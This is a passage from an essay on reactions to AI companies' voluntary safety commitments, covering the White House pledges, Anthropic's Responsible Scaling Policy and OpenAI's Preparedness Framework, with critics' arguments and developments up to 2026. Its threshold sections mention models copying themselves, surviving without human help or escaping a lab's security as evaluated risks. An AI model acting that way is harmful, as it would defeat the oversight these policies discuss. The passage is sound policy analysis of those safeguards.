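The best-known attacks on the promises and the Forum came from press interviews with Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. She told the Financial Times (2023), in *Major AI companies form group to research, keep control of AI*, that the companies' reassurances were "an attempt to avoid regulation; to assert the ability to self-regulate". She said fears of machines taking over distracted from "data theft, surveillance and putting everyone in the gig economy". She wanted a government representing the people to write the rules.

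Bender also criticized the White House commitments in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. "There's no teeth here," she said, and the government shouldn't be "compromising with companies". She thought the wording might be vague because the companies had been willing to accept so little. Mowshowitz had liked the passage about self-replicating models, but to Bender it didn't sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She attributed it to hype about artificial general intelligence, and suggested that Nvidia and IBM might be absent because they engaged less in that hype. Both companies signed the commitments in September.

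That guess was wrong, but her complaint about enforcement doesn't depend on it. Other critics doubted the companies had given up anything. PYMNTS, in *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, reported that observers thought AI firms were already doing many of the things they had promised. Mowshowitz partly agreed but was more optimistic. He presumed the companies wanted to take these precautions and were glad to do so together, so that none would lose ground to its rivals. If he is right, the promises could be useful even though they are poor evidence of sincerity.

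Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, both criticized and defended the commitments within about a week. Nonnecke told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". By 31 July, Nonnecke was arguing in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that the promises might be the strongest step available in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the promised tests and reports would create documents that it could use as evidence. A law forcing companies to open their models to outsiders might also fail in court, a problem that voluntary promises avoid. Nonnecke cited a Maryland law that a court struck down for compelling speech because it required online platforms to publish information about political advertisements.

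This is the best answer to Bender's point about enforcement, but only a partial one. A regulator can hold a company to a clear public statement, but it would have trouble proving that a company had failed to "advance privacy".

Many open-source advocates and accelerationists suspected regulatory capture instead. Some of the plainest accusations come from the technology site Slashdot rather than Twitter. Under its post *Top Tech Companies Form Group Seeking To Control AI* (2023), a highly rated comment translated the Forum's announcement in two ways, as "Please don't regulate us" and as a request that governments copy the founders' own code of conduct, which nobody without their money and head start could follow. Another user thought Google could hire a dozen compliance officers and accept the cost, since the same rules would keep competitors out. Someone else argued that Meta's release of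 powerful open models had already made attempts to control AI more or less pointless.

A forum commenter made the same argument about the White House commitments. The commenter said that large companies already test their products, protect their model weights and employ people to write reports, while a startup that had to do all this would run out of money sooner.

Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes an e/acc reaction from that week, although it concerns Senate testimony rather than the commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned senators of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI by 2025 or 2026. The user "JJ - e/acc" called this "indistinguishable from totalitarian policing of innovation". Another user, Misha, replied, "No it's pretty distinguishable", and explained that the Soviet authorities had made some of his father's laboratory colleagues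 disappear.

The July promises bound only the companies that signed, so they placed no burden on startups, which weakens the capture argument against them. They could hurt small competitors only if they became law, as many supporters hoped they would. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS said in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this "valuable first step" had to lead to binding regulation. The Center for AI Safety also supported the promises as a precedent for law. Bender feared that the promises would replace legislation, while the Slashdot commenters feared they would be written into it. Both could be right only about different promises, if a government turned some of the eight into law and dropped the rest.

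Mark Fagan, who teaches about lobbying at Harvard, took a calmer view of the Forum in a press interview with Confino. He assumed that nobody who lobbies policymakers is an altruist, but said lawmakers would need the companies' knowledge because "Regulators will always be behind". He therefore thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence, since they ultimately write the rules.

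### What the companies could show for it

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford tested whether the companies had kept their word. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of them independently scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

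The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats.

A zero in this study means the authors found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised public reports only under the sixth commitment, and a company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. The 17% therefore reflects how little outsiders could check more than how easy the weights were to steal. But some companies did publish something about each of the three security indicators, so the need for secrecy can't justify all the zeros.

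High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI's broken compute pledge didn't affect its score because the pledge was not one of the White House commitments.

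The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined in May 2024, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. That gap can't be credited to the Forum, because its members are large developers of the kind of model the promises were written for, whereas Palantir and Salesforce are mostly in other businesses. The Forum also admits only companies that have already shown a strong commitment to safety. Membership directly earned points on one indicator, about sharing information on risks, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 points and the gap is almost 34.

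The study's scores also can't show how much the promises as a whole changed what the companies did, because nobody recorded what each company was doing before July 2023. The original seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%. The authors suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's business practices, which is compatible with the critics' view that the companies had promised what they were already doing.

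The authors did find support for Bender's complaint that the commitments lacked teeth, since the White House had created no way to monitor whether the companies complied. They recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. For example, companies could publish a report six months after making their commitments on what they had done to keep each one. They said that a separate set of voluntary White House commitments from 2024, on image-based sexual abuse, already met some of these recommendations.

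## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a set response to dangerous test results, which the White House commitments had lacked. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for a model's level of danger.

The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) came from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities and later renamed itself METR. A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined an RSP as a policy that sets out what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous. The group said it expected voluntary commitments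 to be insufficient. It had helped Anthropic write its policy, as FAS's *Scaling AI Safely* points out, so it was not a neutral observer.

### Alarms and safeguards

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at this level might offer information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be much use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk that somebody will deliberately cause a catastrophe, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

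Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to train an ASL-3 model only if its security made criminals unlikely to steal the weights and made theft significantly expensive for states. The company could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

In Anthropic's unusually concrete test for self-copying, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic would run its tests each time a model's effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. It wanted models to reach the threshold while their effective compute was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly missed the threshold at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4)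 below that level.

This arithmetic works only if abilities grow smoothly with compute. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that they do in his review, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A year into the policy, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) still lists this on its policy updates page, along with smaller lapses such as a round of tests that finished three days late.

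If a model triggered a safety test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could resume after adding the safeguards, or after concluding that the test was too cautious and writing a new one. Mowshowitz worried about this "takesies-backsies" clause, but he also saw why Anthropic might want it, since people will try to avoid triggering a test if they can't reverse the consequences.

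Anthropic offered only a tentative guess at how it would define ASL-4 and promised a proper definition before it trained any ASL-3 model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", although he thought this was probably acceptable.

### October's defenders

The early forum reaction was warm, with little argument. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opened with "Yay Anthropic". GreaterWrong's index shows nine comments under a late September LessWrong post about ARC Evals' definition of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and 70 under a defence of RSPs on 14 October. By then the British government was preparing an AI Safety Summit for the start of November and had asked the leading companies for their safety policies, and people were arguing about what governments might copy.

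Evan Hubinger defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, but he thought that the campaign lacked "any sort of coherent policy position" and that RSPs supplied one, because a lab would have to pass safety tests before it could scale further.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano argued more cautiously that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's creates urgency to develop safeguards and makes a pause more likely if those safeguards come too slowly. He thought a durable, global, enforced pause would reduce risk further, but he expected it to be costly and politically difficult and didn't want it to be the only option.

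Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but since it wasn't, he considered RSPs a "robustly good compromise" between people with different views. The forum user aysja replied that compromise isn't always the answer, because you don't negotiate over how many limbs to give up when somebody wants to kill you.

All three disclosed ties to the policy. Hubinger worked at Anthropic. Christiano had been refining and advocating for the idea. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties make it harder to treat the three endorsements as independent evidence that the policy was good, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

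Oliver Habryka had a broader version of this worry. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a forum dialogue with Greenblatt, he said most people working in AI safety already worked for the companies building the technology. He feared that if he didn't object now, the field would be unable to object later.

### What the critics wanted instead

Simeon Campos wanted AI companies to adopt the risk management that other industries practise, in which a company would state how likely and how severe a harm it would accept. Anthropic had instead used words such as "unlikely". Mowshowitz agreed on this point and asked how many nines of safety "unlikely" was supposed to mean.

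Campos also objected to what he called the White Knight Clause, under which a developer may do something fairly dangerous because a rival is doing something worse. Anyone can use that excuse, since open-source and closed developers can each point to the other. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's version was at least limited, but he didn't think any safety policy should have such a clause. He argued that a company that decides to race ahead should have to break its own policy to do it.

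In a comment under Hubinger's post, Akash Wasil, who wrote about AI policy, worried about what policymakers would hear and imagined the labs saying, "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time". He wasn't convinced that anyone was deliberately diluting the debate, but he thought governments might be willing to start with something stricter and that a weak framework could use up the little political attention available. Robin Hanson had made a similar argument about the White House commitments in July.

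Wasil also complained that Anthropic had named no real conditions under which it would stop. Habryka agreed. He read the policy as letting Anthropic continue as long as it added certain security measures, which it could do at any time, whatever its tests showed. But Christiano praised Anthropic for specifying the test results that would move it to ASL-3, and for requiring its board to approve a definition of ASL-4 before going further. These claims are compatible. Although Anthropic had made clear which results would require a response, it had not described any result so bad that better security wouldn't be enough to restart training.

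The dispute was partly about whether developers should scale by default. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the situation would look much less dire if developers promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and listed what would count as a need. Under an RSP, the developer keeps scaling until a test gives it a reason to stop. Greenblatt thought a good RSP would still put the burden of proof on the lab, but Anthropic's RSP left that for ASL-4.

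Connor Leahy, who had attacked OpenAI's Superalignment plan in July, made the harshest accusation. In a forum essay that October, he and his colleague Gabriel Alfour wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed AI progress should stop but publicly said something milder. They called this lying and gave RSPs as the newest example. Mowshowitz also disliked the habit but didn't consider it lying, since hiding a belief is different from stating a false one. Either way, the charge fits Karnofsky poorly, because he had publicly said he would prefer a pause.

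### The word "responsible"

Most of this discussion took place in long forum posts and comments, but James Payor made one of the clearest objections to the name in a tweet, writing that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest. He thought "responsible scaling" presumed that scaling responsibly was possible and that there was no reason to just stop, which seemed designed to make a coordinated halt harder. He otherwise liked the content.

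Habryka quoted the tweet approvingly in his dialogue with Greenblatt. He suggested the name "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would oblige companies to say when they would stop and restart, so that others could criticise the conditions. Greenblatt also preferred that name, but wondered whether names mattered so much. OpenAI avoided the disputed word, and both Mowshowitz and FAS preferred its name, "Preparedness Framework".

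The more serious question was whether RSPs would replace laws or lead to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the summit that RSPs were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". The philosopher Toby Ord welcomed this, saying that much of the criticism had assumed RSPs were substitutes, and that "as prototypes for regulation, there is a much stronger case for them". Mowshowitz reprinted Ord's remark without giving its origin. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Soares judged that none of the policies the companies had submitted were close to adequate, though some were importantly better than others.

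Amodei's prediction has proved fairly accurate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That doesn't settle Wasil's objection, because nobody knows whether governments would have passed stricter laws without the frameworks.

Amodei also said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. For Amodei, that is between one and three working weeks. Mowshowitz said this shouldn't be dismissed as cheap talk, and he gave Anthropic more credit for promising to arrange its finances so it could afford a pause. But he ended the review by saying that until the companies filled in the missing parts, it was "ultimately all cheap talk".

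### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI had given the summit only a statement of principles, which Mowshowitz said didn't commit the company to anything. On 18 December, OpenAI published its much more specific Preparedness Framework, which scored each model in four categories and used the worst score as the model's overall risk. OpenAI admitted in the opening lines that the scientific study of catastrophic risks had "fallen far short of where we need to be".

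The two upper levels, High and Critical, mattered most. A model that still scored High after safeguards could not be released, and one that still scored Critical could not be developed further. The descriptions below mostly follow the paraphrases in Mowshowitz's review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023).

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself, or carries out a detailed attack plan | Develops the most advanced exploits by itself, or devises and executes new attacks from a general goal |
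| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Lets an expert create a new kind of threat, or someone with introductory training create a known one | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or does the whole engineering process |
| Persuasion | Is as effective as somebody who changes opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
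| Autonomy | Does open-ended research work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself at a profit, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research with no human help |

OpenAI would test at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic would test at every fourfold increase. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's framework exceeded his expectations.

Other readers worried about the table's right-hand column. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the labs' safety policies closely, first wrote in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023) that "today is a good day for AI safety". But a day later he added that the thresholds seemed "way too high", because a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. He said this would be a fatal flaw and asked for counterarguments.

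Mowshowitz also found the thresholds too high, but the term "post-mitigation" alarmed him most. OpenAI could continue developing a model with Critical abilities as long as its safeguards brought the score down to High. His response was "No no no no no!" A safeguard might stop a model from answering certain requests, but the model would still have the underlying ability during training, when the safeguard might fail or not yet be in place. He wanted OpenAI to stop as soon as further training might produce a Critical model.

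Mowshowitz also described a thread by Gunn, a biologist, who called the proposed process for testing biological risks nonsense and thought OpenAI had apparently written it without consulting any scientist. Mowshowitz found this a bit harsh because he thought Gunn was judging the document as a laboratory protocol, which it wasn't yet. Tejal Patwardhan, who worked on OpenAI's Preparedness team, was delighted that "the same lab that made ChatGPT would also ship so hard on safety", but Mowshowitz wasn't ready to praise OpenAI that strongly.

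### A board with an override

OpenAI published the framework a month after its board fired Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Under the framework, the Preparedness team would test models, an advisory group would review the results, and OpenAI's leaders would decide what to do, though the board could reverse their decision.

Mowshowitz was pleased that the directors now had "options other than firing the CEO", but he asked how anyone would make sure that they received the information they needed and felt able to use their power. This was a reasonable question after November, when the old board's authority to dismiss Altman did it little good once the staff rebelled. Overruling Altman on a single release would be less drastic and so might provoke less resistance, but directors would still have to be willing to confront him.

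Mowshowitz wanted the testing team, the advisory group, the leaders and the board each to have a veto over risky steps. He gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't stop it.

The crisis doesn't seem to have ruined the framework's reception among its closest readers. In early December Mowshowitz had warned of possible "fallout from recent events" at OpenAI, yet two weeks later the framework raised his opinion of the company, though he said it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024), Wasil similarly called such efforts useful but expected voluntary commitments from individual labs to be insufficient.

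OpenAI later simplified the scale to just High and Critical in the framework's second version, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). He could see the argument that the lower levels no longer did anything, because every decent model would be at least Medium and everyone had agreed that Medium was safe to release. But he missed having a full scale for comparing models.

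In 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. The 2023 rules would have let OpenAI keep developing such a model only if safeguards lowered its score to High, and release it only if they lowered the score to Medium. The rating alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke those rules, because they applied to scores after safeguards and OpenAI had replaced them by then. But Mowshowitz had wanted the framework to prevent OpenAI from building a model with Critical abilities at all.

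### What happened to the promise to pause

In March 2025 Anthropic partly met its earlier commitment by clarifying which abilities would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, including giving substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme and fully automating entry-level AI research. But it was hard to tell whether a model had reached such a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the research thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

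Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version dropped the unconditional promise to pause, but Anthropic still promised to stay in line with the recommendations when it could be confident that its relevant competitors were doing the same.

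Anthropic argued that one careful developer could make the world less safe by stopping alone, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Campos had warned about similar reasoning in 2023, when it was an exception in the policy, and Anthropic had now made it central. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage.

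Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic can reply that it always said it would revise the policy, with its board's approval. Christiano had said in 2023 that independent oversight would be better, and Mowshowitz had wanted it specifically for changes that loosened the rules. Habryka had noticed that people treated RSPs as "no-take-backsies" promises, but Anthropic's amendment procedure never guaranteed that the policy's commitments would stay in place.

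The new version added regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which the company would publish every three to six months and aim to have outsiders review. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the dangers than under the old policy, but they have a weaker promise to hold the company to. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and its summary of the May revision doesn't mention restoring the old commitment.

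On 30 November 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a six-week delay to the general release of Anthropic's newest model so that researchers could strengthen its safeguards. The essay listed the company's steps as voluntary actions. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

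This was a delay in releasing a model, whereas Habryka and Mowshowitz had complained in 2023 that the policy lacked firm conditions for stopping training. It is also doubtful that the delay cost the company much, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.
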